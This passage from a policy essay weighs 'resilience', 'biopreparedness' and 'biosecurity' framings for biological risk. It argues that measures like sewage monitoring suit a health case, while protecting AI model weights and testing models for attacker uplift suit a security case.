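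Resilience is a good argument for masks, clean air and hospital grants, but it is less useful for deciding what an AI model should refuse to answer, and it may not deter someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths. Mauroni prefers "biopreparedness", which covers everything from prevention to recovery, and would reserve "biosecurity" for stopping unauthorised people from getting dangerous organisms. This terminology is clearer, but it contains one of the words that NIH has just deleted.

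Choosing a frame for each measure makes more sense than choosing one for the whole subject. Sewage monitoring and hospital beds help regardless of what caused an outbreak, so advocates can make a health case for them without mentioning terrorists. Protecting model weights from theft and testing what an attacker could learn from a model are mainly responses to people who mean harm, so the honest case for them is a security case. That case also justifies keeping a few details secret. Advocates who use both arguments should give ASPR and DHS the same estimate of the risk, because officials in the two departments talk to each other.
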